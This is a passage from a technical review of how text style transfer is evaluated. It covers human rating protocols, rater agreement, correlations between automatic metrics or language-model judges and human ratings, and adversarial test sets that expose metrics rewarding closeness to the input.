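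One example starts from a sentence about fluid in the lungs causing "dyspnea and crackles on auscultation". Style Transformer rewrote it as "Fluid accumulation in the lungs may cause attention and literally on 4.4." The classifier labeled this as language for patients, and its BLEU against the source was 51.4, compared with 0 for the human rewrite. Workers gave it 0.33 out of 1 for both content and understanding, and 0 for grammar.

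Crowd workers gave full marks on all three questions to "Fluid may be surgically in the lungs and may cause shortness of breath," even though "surgically" makes no sense in that sentence. They can recognize obvious nonsense but still overlook a serious error in a sentence that otherwise reads well, so medical rewrites also need a reader with medical training.

### Hiding the style words

Raters also disagree about whether a sentiment rewrite preserves content, because they have to ignore the words that were supposed to change and may not agree on which words those are. Mir and colleagues therefore masked those words. They trained a simple classifier on positive and negative Yelp reviews, listed the words that most influenced its predictions, and replaced each listed word with a placeholder in both the input and the output. They kept the list conservative to avoid hiding words that carried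 content.

Three raters judged 244 outputs from each of three systems. Hiding the style words raised agreement (kappa) for every system, for example from 0.158 to 0.289 for the cross-aligned autoencoder.

Changing the question about naturalness improved agreement more. Raters chose the more natural of the input and the output, without knowing which was which, instead of rating each output from 1 to 5. Average kappa was 0.526. Two options are easier to agree on than five, so Mir and colleagues also divided the old ratings into "natural" and "unnatural", which gave a kappa of 0.170 or 0.312, depending on the cut-off. For style, asking how much the input and output differed was no more reliable than rating the output alone.

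Masking doesn't help with every kind of degenerate output. Unrelated text still fails on content because its subject remains visible. But if "furthermore" and "moreover" are on the list of masked words, an input with those words added looks like the original plus two placeholders, and raters will probably give it a high score for content. A retrieval system can also score well on naturalness, because a person wrote the sentences it returns. Masking is also harder to apply to formality, where style and content are less easy to separate into different words.

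### What 97 papers left unspecified

Readers can't tell which failures a human evaluation could have caught unless the paper describes the evaluation. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) examined 97 papers, 69 of which used human raters. In 31 of the 69, it was unclear who the raters were. Only two papers reported what they paid raters, and 42% didn't specify how many people judged each output. Among the evaluations that used crowd workers, 31% described some form of quality control, such as a qualification test.

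Just 20% of the papers reported agreement between raters, and only four released their ratings. Briakou and colleagues estimate that if all the papers had released their ratings, researchers would have had more than 10,000 judgments each for style, meaning and fluency. They could also have rechecked old results, for instance by counting how many outputs succeeded on every question.

The formats varied too. Direct ratings were much more common than comparisons, and five-point scales were the most popular, but some papers used three, six or ten points. Papers also used the same name for different criteria. Raters might judge grammar in one paper and naturalness in another, and both results would be reported as fluency, although a grammatical sentence can sound unnatural. Only 19% of the papers based their style question on earlier work.

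Most papers evaluated around 100 outputs per system. At that size, a success rate of 50% has a sampling error of about 10 percentage points either way, so many small leads of one system over another are probably due to chance. Ostheimer and colleagues, whose later review probably covers many of the same papers, found that only 2 of 68 human evaluations reported a statistically significant difference between systems. They judged 67 of the 68 to be inadequately described.

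Briakou and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they recruited and paid raters, how they selected outputs, how many systems and outputs they evaluated, how many ratings each output received, how much the raters agreed, and the exact form of each question. For metric gaming, it also matters whether raters saw the input and whether the researchers combined the answers for each output before averaging.

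### Judging rewrites by language models

Large language models write fluently, so the errors that remain are harder to see. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to fix only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The new sentence is grammatical and uses similar ideas, but it reverses the claim. Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning with embeddings rather than raters. A person could spot the reversal by comparing the two versions, but would have no reason to suspect it from the output alone.

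Recent human studies mostly concern authorship transfer, where the target is one person's style. Thillainathan and colleagues had three raters judge each of 250 outputs, 50 from each of five systems. GPT-5.1 scored 1.51 out of 2 for meaning, second to their own system, AuthorMix, but its style accuracy was 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. TinyStyler's style accuracy was 0.61, close to the best score of 0.63, but its fluency was 0.49, while the other four systems scored between 0.77 and 0.89. If the raters had judged only style, TinyStyler would have looked nearly as good as AuthorMix.

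Shin and colleagues showed workers eight texts by the target author, followed by the source text and its rewrite in random order. Workers chose which of the two the author was more likely to have written, and separately rated the similarity of their content from 0 to 2. The majority chose GPT-5.4's rewrite over the source 47% of the time, compared with 61% for HyperStyler's.

This format made workers choose one of the two texts, so they would have to guess if a system returned the source unchanged. The copy would win about half the time and get full marks for content. Shin and colleagues combine the two answers with a geometric mean, and their published values are consistent with calculating it for each output and then averaging. On that basis, unless the researchers removed identical pairs, a system that copied every source text would score about 0.50, higher than any of the seven systems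 tested. The best of them, HyperStyler, scored 0.46.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) asks human raters to compare two rewrites at a time and offers both "Tie" and "Neither" as answers, so raters can reject both rewrites when both are bad. Raters first judge style against an example of the target style, then meaning against the original text. They can also mark what drove their choice on style, such as structure, tone, vocabulary or capitalization. If nearly everyone marked only vocabulary, the system might have just inserted a few typical words.

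Raters often decline to choose when they have the option. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* found that human answers were heavily skewed towards indecisive labels. It then compared automatic metrics with only the decisive answers, which left out the cases people found hardest.

Human ratings also depend on the reference text. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), raters saw an original post and two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that sounded more like the same writer. An unchanged copy would be very hard to beat on this question, but it would leave the writer as easy to identify as before. The study did address another unintended clue, boilerplate such as "[Your Name]" in some competing rewrites. The researchers repeated the analysis without those items, and their system still came out ahead.

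Judges agree little about authors' styles in these studies. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read much like kappa, was 0.11 for style in Thillainathan and colleagues' study. It was 0.10 in Shin and colleagues' study, although that study admitted only workers who had matched three texts to the right authors, a test that someone guessing would pass one time in eight. The student-text study had an alpha of 0.103 but a Gwet's AC1 of 0.303. Alpha can be low when nearly everyone prefers the same system, because it then treats much of their agreement as chance. AC1 is less affected by this, but even 0.303 is only fair agreement, so small differences in these style scores deserve little weight.

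### Questions that catch each kind of cheat

To catch copying, researchers should ask raters whether the output is closer to the target style than the input is, and allow "no difference" as an answer. They should also include a system that returns its input unchanged. This takes little extra work and shows what score a system can get under the protocol by doing nothing.

To catch outputs unrelated to the input, raters need to see the input and judge separately whether each output keeps its meaning. A side-by-side choice isn't enough, because a bad paraphrase can beat a worse one. The evaluation then has to combine the content and style ratings for each output, as the medical study does. The content scale also has to be strict. Shin and colleagues' top score requires only 75% of the two texts to be the same, which leaves room for important omissions.

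The best question to ask raters about added style words depends on the purpose of the rewrite. For medical texts, researchers could ask whether a patient would find the new version easier to understand. For formality, they could ask raters whether they would send the sentence in a formal letter. Raters should see the complete output when they answer these questions, even if the researchers hide the style words when asking about content.

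Researchers can also test the protocol by mixing known degenerate outputs with the real ones. They could add ten copies of inputs, ten unrelated sentences and ten inputs with added style words. Having three people judge each one would cost $4.50 before fees, at the 5 cents per pair that Krishna and colleagues paid. If raters accept most of the degenerate outputs of one kind, the study can't show that the real systems didn't produce that kind too.

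## How closely automatic metrics and language-model judges agree with people

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers use automatic metrics for most routine comparisons. To find out whether a metric is reliable, they run it on outputs that people have already rated and compare the two sets of scores. This is called meta-evaluation, and it usually measures agreement by correlation.

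### What a correlation can show

Suppose that output i has a metric score of mᵢ and a human rating of hᵢ. Pearson's r is

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √( Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² )

where m̄ and h̄ are the averages. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the outputs matters. Kendall's τ works with pairs of outputs:

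τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

Researchers can correlate a metric with human ratings over individual sentences or over the average scores of whole systems, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose that differences between systems account for 10% of the variance in both the metric's scores and the human ratings, and that the metric captures these differences perfectly. The other 90% is noise, which is independent between the metric and the raters. The correlation over single sentences is then only 0.10. Averaging each system over 100 sentences cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, so the correlation between system averages is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 0.92. The metric is therefore nearly useless for judging a single sentence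 but very good at ranking systems. The system-level correlation is the relevant one for choosing between two finished systems, while using the metric as a training reward or to pick the best of several candidates requires the sentence-level one.

Neither figure shows that a metric is hard to game. In the outputs of ordinary systems, some properties tend to occur together, such as sharing words with the input and keeping its meaning. A metric can therefore agree well with people while measuring only one of these properties, and an output can cheat the metric by having that property without the other. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings on 990 ordinary outputs. Now add ten cheats that the metric scores 1.5 standard deviations above average and people score 1.5 below. The correlation falls only to 0.66, even though the metric is badly wrong about all ten, and it stays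 at 0.70 if the sample contains no cheats.

Correlation also does not depend on the level of the scores. Adding 0.3 to every similarity score leaves the correlation unchanged, but many more bad outputs would then pass a fixed cut-off.

### Early studies of sentiment and formality

Mir and colleagues also compared their human ratings of Yelp outputs with automatic metrics. A classifier's score for the target style had an average Pearson correlation of 0.52 or 0.54 with human ratings of the change in style, depending on the classifier. Using the change in the classifier's probabilities between input and output raised this to 0.54 or 0.56, a gain well within the error margins. For content, with the sentiment words masked, the correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for BLEU and 0.48 for word mover's distance. Perplexity had no significant correlation with naturalness. They instead trained classifiers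 to tell human inputs from machine outputs, and the better type matched raters' judgments of which text was more natural 66% of the time.

*Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* tested metrics for formality transfer in four languages, using existing ratings of five systems in each. The table gives sentence-level Spearman correlations for some of the metrics. The regressor predicts a degree of formality. The chrF metric compares sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit when a system corrects a misspelled word.

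| Metric | English | Italian | Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: formality regressor | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Content: chrF against the input | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Content: source BLEU | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Content: reference BLEU | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Fluency: likelihood under XLM-R | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Fluency: perplexity of a five-word model | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

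The paper criticizes yes-or-no style classifiers, which did well on human-written sentences, with an F1 of 0.90 in English, but made more mistakes on text of middling formality, where most system outputs fell. Testing a classifier on human rewrites therefore makes it look more reliable than it is. In the formality papers the study reviewed, the system with the best automatic style score differed from the one human raters judged best 59% of the time.

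Reference BLEU was the worst content metric for single sentences, but the best at ranking whole systems. It put 30 of 40 pairs of systems in the same order as the raters, against 25 for the formality regressor, 22 for chrF and 19 for the XLM-R fluency score, which is about chance level. The comparison was a little unfair to the other three metrics, because each measures one part of quality and the human ranking covered overall quality. The paper calls the result suggestive because there were only five systems per language.

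Agreement with people on ordinary systems isn't enough. For example, the metric that best matched human rankings of real systems also ranks copied inputs well above STRAP on GYAFC.

*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) covered transfer in both directions between formal and informal. Two proficient English speakers rated each of 640 outputs from eight published systems on a scale of 0 to 100. The raters agreed closely about content (a correlation of 0.86) but much less about style (0.52). For style, the researchers compared a classifier trained on GYAFC with a regressor and a second classifier, both trained on a separate set of formality ratings.

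| Style metric | Test accuracy | System level (r) | Sentence level (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GYAFC | 94.4% | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, formality ratings | 58.6% | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Regressor, formality ratings | – | 0.93 | 0.33 |

A classifier that was right only 58.6% of the time still had a system-level correlation of 0.93 with human judgments, because the eight systems differed so much in quality that even a poor metric could rank them. When Lai and colleagues kept only the best systems, the correlations fell, especially for the regressor. Agreement also depends on the coefficient used, since the two classifiers had similar τ values but sentence-level Pearson correlations of 0.67 and 0.33.

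These results seem to contradict the earlier advice to use regressors. One likely reason is that the raters answered different questions. Lai and colleagues asked whether a sentence fitted the target style, which is close to what a classifier predicts, while the four-language study used ratings of formality on a seven-point scale. The GYAFC classifier was also trained on the same kind of text it graded. A researcher should probably pick the metric whose output matches the question, then check it on systems of similar quality.

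Raters scored the human rewrites lower on content, on average, than the outputs of five of the eight systems. The human rewrites also changed the most words, with a BLEU score against the source of 29, compared with 47 to 65 for the systems. Raters who compare an output with its input may simply reward similarity to the input, and a metric that does the same will then correlate well with them. Lai and colleagues found the highest correlations for COMET and BLEURT, two neural metrics trained on human ratings. They advise against using surface overlap with the input as a measure, because it rewards copying.

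Perplexity agreed well with human judgments when the target was formal English, with a correlation of 0.96 at system level and a τ of 0.52 for sentences. For informal targets, these fell to 0.65 and 0.35. Good informal writing can be unpredictable. Even under a language model trained on informal text, the human informal rewrites had a perplexity of 115, while the outputs of the BART system had 24.

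Of the 89 papers that Ostheimer and colleagues analysed, 21 used only automatic evaluation, and 33 used at least one metric that no one had validated against human ratings. Twenty of the 35 content metrics and 9 of the 23 style metrics lacked validation. These counts are lenient because they assume that a metric validated on one task is valid on all of them. Ostheimer and colleagues say they know of no study that tested this assumption, and there is good reason to doubt it, since changing sentiment is different from changing formality.

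Even validated metrics agree well with human judgments in some studies but not in others. Mir and colleagues did not find perplexity useful, while Pang and Gimpel reported a high correlation. Cao and colleagues found a high correlation for source BLEU on medical texts, but another group found a low one on a different task. Calling a metric "validated" therefore tells readers little unless the researcher also names the style, the systems and the level at which they calculated the correlation.

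### Sentiment and toxicity in three languages

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared older metrics with newer ones and with language-model judges on sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and on detoxification in English and Hindi. The rated outputs came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several fine-tuned BART models, so most of the text was probably fluent.

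GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged each output on a scale from 1 to 5, using prompts that explained the task. In one example, the input "so he can charge a bloody fortune for them" had become a sentence about "a fair amount of money". For style, the judges rated how completely the sentiment had changed. For content, they were told to ignore sentiment and compare the remaining information. For fluency, they received only the output.

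Mukherjee and colleagues also built hybrid metrics. One version was a weighted geometric mean of the three metrics that correlated best with the human ratings, with weights tuned on those same ratings. Because the hybrids were tested on the ratings used to build them, their results are best read as an upper limit. The table gives Pearson correlations for metrics that need no human rewrite, which generally did better than those that do.

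| Metric | Sentiment, English | Sentiment, Hindi | Sentiment, Bengali | Toxicity, English | Toxicity, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: classifier decision | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Style: Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Style: hybrid | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Style: GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Style: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
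| Content: source BLEU | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Content: cosine similarity | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Content: hybrid | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Content: GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fluency: GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Fluency: GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Overall: older metrics combined | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
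| Overall: best new combination | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Overall: GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

On style, GPT-4 agrees with human ratings far more closely than any other method tested. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the distribution of style has shifted from input to output, is clearly better than a yes-or-no classifier, but the hybrid adds almost nothing to it. Llama 3.1 8B barely agrees with people on the five-point scale. Its correlation on English sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.49 with a yes-or-no prompt, so the scale evidently caused some of the disagreement.

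The older metrics, when combined, agree very poorly with human ratings. Their overall score is a geometric mean of the classifier decision, cosine similarity and perplexity, and perplexity tracks the fluency ratings so poorly that it mostly adds noise. Anyone who combines three measures should first check that each one predicts the ratings it stands for.

GPT-4's advantage is much less clear on content preservation. Mukherjee and colleagues write that it beats the traditional metrics, but in their results cosine similarity has a higher Pearson correlation with human ratings on English sentiment and Hindi toxicity. GPT-4 has the higher Spearman correlation on English sentiment, at 0.36 against 0.27 for cosine similarity. Pearson's r gives a lot of weight to a few extreme outputs, so cosine similarity may identify the worst failures well but rank the other outputs poorly.

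This matters for gaming because only the content check can catch an unrelated sentence in the target style. GPT-4's content correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 may understate how well it would catch one, since an unrelated review is easier to spot than a slightly altered one. But the rated outputs included neither a copy nor a mixture baseline, so these figures don't show how well GPT-4 would catch such a sentence.

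### Predicting the ratings instead of correlating with them

Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, argue that correlation is the wrong way to evaluate metrics of subjective qualities. It assumes that a metric relates to the ratings in the same way everywhere, and tied or lopsided ratings distort it. It also has no reference point, so a correlation of 0.4 might be poor where raters agree closely but impressive where they hardly agree.

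Their task was to rewrite a source text in the style of an example text. They started from 1,002 English pairs, mostly stories, reviews and encyclopedia articles, and had native speakers correct machine translations of them. The final data cover Bengali, English, Filipino, French, Frisian, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Slovenian and Swahili, with 10,038 instances in all. Nine language models supplied the rewrites, two per instance, and three people rated each rewrite on four qualities:

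- style accuracy, or how well it matches the example's style
- factual accuracy, or whether it adds facts found in neither text
- leakage, or whether it carries over unwanted content from the style example
- usability, or whether it is a useful rewrite of the source

Leakage is the most relevant to metric gaming, since pasting in sentences from the style example can raise a style score.

Jangra and de Wynter tested 32 metrics, including edit distance, word-for-word overlap, several embeddings and 21 language-model judges. They replaced correlation with a prediction problem:

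1. Convert each metric's scores to the scale that the human raters used, separately for each language and quality. The judges already use that scale, so their scores stay as they are.
2. Train a regression model to predict the raters' combined score from the metric's score. Raters who agreed more with the others count for more.
3. Test the predictions on instances held out from training and calculate the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between prediction and rating.
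4. Compare this error with two anchors. One is the error from always guessing the average rating (MAE₀), and the other is the average error of one human rater in predicting the other two (MAE_H).

The final score is the share of the gap between the anchors that the metric closes:

Ψ = (MAE₀ − MAE of the metric) / (MAE₀ − MAE_H)

A Ψ of 0 means the metric is no better than always guessing the average rating, and 1 means it predicts the consensus as well as a single human rater does. If guessing the average is off by 1.0 points, a human rater by 0.4 and the metric by 0.7, then Ψ is (1.0 − 0.7) / (1.0 − 0.4), or 0.5. The table compares Ψ with the more common Spearman correlation for style. LaBSE is a multilingual embedding model that compares meaning, and verbatim overlap measures copied text.

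| Metric | Style, correlation | Style, Ψ | Factual, Ψ | Leakage, Ψ | Usability, Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.73 | – |
| Verbatim overlap | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.69 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
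| All judges combined | – | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All metrics combined | – | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

When agreement with people is measured by correlation, the best language-model judges do far better on style than the simple metrics, which show no useful agreement. After calibration, LaBSE and verbatim overlap match or beat every individual judge. An embedding model trained to represent writing style scored higher still, at 0.59, but it covers only three of the ten languages.

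LaBSE rose so far in the ranking after calibration largely because its correlation with style was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese. Positive and negative correlations cancel out when averaged over languages, but calibration fits the direction separately for each language, so the negative correlations become useful too.

LaBSE can fairly be defended as a predictor, but there is reason to be wary of using it as a measure of style. If closeness to the example predicts good style in one language and bad style in another, LaBSE is presumably measuring something that happens to accompany style in each set of outputs. The same applies to verbatim overlap. In a language where more overlap predicts higher ratings, a system could raise its predicted style score by copying phrases from the example. A researcher would have to score leakage for the same output to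 catch this.

Calibration is similarly limited because it describes how a metric related to quality only in the outputs that people rated. That relation may not hold for outputs from a system trained to raise the metric. The remedy is to have people rate a fresh sample from each new system and check whether the old calibration still predicts their ratings, which costs money. Even without this check, the simple metrics need human ratings for every language and quality, so they are cheaper to run than judges but still cost money to set up.

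The combination of all metrics reaches 0.78 on style, nearly double that of the best metric available in all ten languages. Each metric contributes only a little of the information about style. On leakage, where a few metrics already do well, combining metrics helps much less. A larger combination should also be harder to game, since a degenerate output has to score well on more metrics at once. But the regression model sorts outputs by their metric scores, so a degenerate output with the same scores as a good rewrite gets the same predicted rating.

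Averages over ten languages also obscure the results for English style, where the combined judges scored 0.00, as did the combined string metrics and embeddings. Jangra and de Wynter attribute the poor English scores to ratings that varied little, which makes the constant guess hard to beat, and to close agreement among the raters, which sets a high human standard. So the finding that simple metrics match strong judges on style comes from the other languages, and in English it mostly means that both failed. At the other extreme, some metrics scored above 1 on Japanese usability because one rater often disagreed with the other two.

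The judges did much better at comparing two rewrites when the raters had a clear preference. Strong judges agreed with people almost perfectly on facts and leakage, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.9 or more, but the highest kappa on style was 0.52. These comparisons left out all the close calls, so even the style figure overstates how well the judges agree with people.

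The leakage results are encouraging because they suggest that a judge given both texts can notice content that came from the wrong one. But the researchers had chosen the nine models for their coherent output, and most rewrites had little leakage, so the data can't show how the metrics would handle copied inputs, fixed sentences or added style words. The method could easily include such outputs. Researchers could have people rate a few hundred of them, divide them between the training and test data, and report the error on them separately so that the ordinary outputs don't hide it.

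### Why studies disagree about language-model judges

GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings on English sentiment, but in a newer study no judge exceeded 0.40 on style. The difference in task explains much of this gap. A reader can usually tell from one sentence whether a review has become positive, but judging whether a text matches a writer's style means noticing rhythm, vocabulary, tone and structure across a longer passage and deciding how much each one counts. GPT-4's style correlation was also lower for toxicity than for sentiment, which fits this explanation.

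Averaging explains other differences in reported agreement. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.858 between a judge and human raters on style. This correlation was calculated from average scores for five models and four target styles, so it shows that the judge can rank models. As with the system averages in the formality studies, the correlation could be high even if the judge is unreliable on individual outputs.

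A metric's accuracy also depends on how difficult the comparison is. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* tested whether metrics could identify which of two texts was closer in style to a reference text, with the right answer determined by how the researchers had built the pair. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when the wrong text came from another author and another kind of writing, such as a news report instead of a blog. When the two authors wrote the same kind of text, it was right 81% of the time. When a language model had written both candidates, one with a sample of the author's writing and one without, GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time and BLEU 63%, a difference within the margin of error. This last setting is the closest to grading modern style transfer, and the more expensive GPT-4.1 had its smallest advantage over BLEU there.

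The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right text only 16% of the time in the easiest setting, where guessing would give 50%. A result that far below chance suggests a systematic error, perhaps in how the model interpreted the instructions. This model also did so badly at rating sentiment, and Jangra and de Wynter found that it returned no usable score for a third of their individual ratings. Stronger models were much more reliable, but Claude Opus 4.8 still failed on 3% of ratings overall and 14% of those in Swahili. If researchers silently drop these cases, the judge's average no longer covers the whole test set. For detoxification, they should check whether the failures are refusals to read toxic text, because the dropped cases would then be the ones that matter most.

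A strong language-model judge is reasonable for checking sentiment or obvious toxicity, and for ranking systems that differ a lot. Its score for how well a single sentence matches someone's style is much less trustworthy. The nine-language detoxification study *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) also calls judges promising but acknowledges their limits.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions the assumption that a language model can stand in for a human judge, which it traces partly to how well these models now produce human-like text. But a model that writes like a person may not rate text as a person would. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a language-model judge's ratings of human-written stories with people's ratings, and only one of 11 subjective qualities had a Kendall correlation above 0.30. For surprise the correlation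 was 0.01, so the judge's scores had almost no relation to readers' opinions. The study covered creativity rather than style transfer, but it shows that a judge can score a quality it can't assess.

A judge might also give good marks to a stock phrase in the right tone, or to a polished sentence with almost no content. Correlations measured on coherent rewrites can't rule this out, for the same reason they can't rule out cheating on BLEU. Test sets in which word overlap is a misleading guide to meaning can expose such weaknesses. A researcher can also run the judge, with the prompt that will be used for grading, on the kinds of degenerate output already suggested for checking human raters, plus one fixed sentence for every input. If the judge passes more than a handful of these, its correlation with people on ordinary outputs is no reason to trust it to evaluate a system trained to maximize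 its scores.

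## Test sets built so that weak metrics fail

Correlations on ordinary outputs can't show whether a content metric measures meaning or only closeness to the input. *Mind the Style Gap: Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) introduces a test set that separates the two.

### A bold rewrite and a timid one

Each source sentence in the set has two rewrites. The first changes the style a lot and uses quite different words, but keeps the content. The second changes the style less and stays close to the original wording, but contains a content error. A metric that rewards closeness to the input will tend to wrongly score the second rewrite higher.

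In one example, the task is to make "I don't appreciate your lack of effort" more polite. The bold rewrite is "I would like to express my concern regarding the effort being put forth." The timid one is "I would appreciate less effort in the area." Three of the timid version's eight words occur in the source, compared with two of 13 in the bold version, so word overlap is higher for the timid version even though it means the speaker wants less effort. Human annotators found both versions polite but gave the timid one a poor rating for content, while the similarity metrics ranked it above the bold one.

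Each timid rewrite contains one of three kinds of error, adapted from a study of mistakes in text simplification: it replaces a piece of information, omits one, or adds one that wasn't in the original. In one example of replacement, "I just wanna binge-watch Netflix all weekend, fr" becomes a more formal sentence about Hulu.

The set has 500 rewrites. Pauli and colleagues wrote 100 by hand, 50 that change the sentiment of news headlines and 50 that detoxify sentences from ParaDetox. GPT-4o-mini generated the other 400, along with their source sentences. Of these, 100 make headlines catchier, 100 make emails more polite, 100 make requests more persuasive and 100 make slangy sentences more formal. For the timid versions, they prompted the model to stay as close as possible to the original wording and make a mistake.

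Three crowd workers, from a pool of five, rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for style and content. The average style rating was 4.27, so most of the rewrites changed the style. For content, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.768, far above the roughly 0.1 that studies of authors' styles report. Some of that agreement comes from the design, because raters agree more easily when half of the outputs contain a deliberate mistake.

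### Why the same metrics did well on older data

Pauli and colleagues ran the same metrics on eight existing collections of human ratings, five of system outputs and three of human rewrites. The collections covered sentiment, formality, simplification, medical language and the toning down of inappropriate arguments. The table gives Spearman correlations with content ratings, and the first two columns show averages over the collections. Every metric compares the output with the source. QuestEval, which comes from work on summaries, generates questions and checks whether the answers from the two texts match. The judge is the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.

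| Content metric | System outputs | Human rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| METEOR | 0.57 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B judge | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

On system outputs, BERTScore and BLEURT beat the judge and take much less compute to run, so a researcher who had only those results would sensibly choose one of them. On the new set, the judge is far ahead and BLEU does slightly worse than chance.

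The metrics are identical in all three columns, so the explanation must be in the outputs. In an invented example, each set has 100 outputs, 50 faithful and 50 with errors, and the metric measures only closeness to the source.

| Set | Faithful, close | Faithful, distant | Error, close | Error, distant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical older systems | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Bold and timid rewrites | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | −0.6 |

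Pooling the two sets gives a correlation of exactly 0. In the first set, most outputs that stray from the source come from bad systems that have lost the meaning, so closeness to the source is a good guide to whether the meaning was kept. This is due to the mix of outputs, not the metric. Human rewrites, by contrast, nearly always keep the content, so they contain few serious errors for a metric to miss. Pauli and colleagues argue that such data doesn't test the metrics' limits.

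Others had noticed parts of the problem. Pauli and colleagues cite Scialom and colleagues, who found in work on simplification that system outputs with poor fluency also tend to have poor content, which produces spurious correlations. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, make the more general complaint that researchers validate metrics across arbitrary system outputs, then apply them to a much narrower set.

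The average of −0.13 for BLEU also combines two different results. On the hand-written rewrites, BLEU's correlation with content ratings is −0.79 for sentiment and −0.51 for toxicity. On the four kinds of rewrite by GPT-4o-mini, it lies between −0.07 and −0.15, and none of these values differs significantly from zero. The strong negative correlations therefore come only from 100 rewrites that the researchers wrote themselves, knowing what they were trying to expose. On the other 400, closeness to the source was uninformative about the content ratings, which is still a bad result for a content metric, but a much less severe one.

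Comparing outputs with a human rewrite didn't help either. Pauli and colleagues wrote references for the hand-made part of the set, and BLEU computed against these references had correlations of −0.49 on sentiment and −0.51 on toxicity.

Reversing the sign of a metric with such a strong negative correlation would also give it an excellent score. On the sentiment rewrites, minus source BLEU would have a correlation of 0.79, higher than the judge's 0.72, although it only rewards outputs for differing from the input. On the older sentiment data, its correlation would be −0.51. A good result on the new set alone is therefore no better evidence than a good result on the old ones. The 70B judge is convincing because its correlation is at least 0.53 in every column.

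Pauli and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using similarity metrics to evaluate style transfer. That seems right for BLEU, METEOR and cosine similarity as measures of content. It is less clear for BLEURT, because its correlation reached 0.46 on formality and 0.37 on toxicity in the new set. Source BLEU also remains useful for detecting copies.

### Measuring content while allowing for style

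A content measure that allows for style must separate the changes the task called for from other changes. The simplest way is to list the style words and ignore them. Mir and colleagues masked such words for both automatic metrics and human raters. *Rethinking Sentiment Style Transfer* (2021), a follow-up that Pauli and colleagues cite, extracts the list automatically. Lists work well for sentiment, where words like "great" and "horrible" carry most of the change, but poorly for politeness. No list of polite words would cover "I would like to express my concern regarding", because almost every word in it is neutral by itself.

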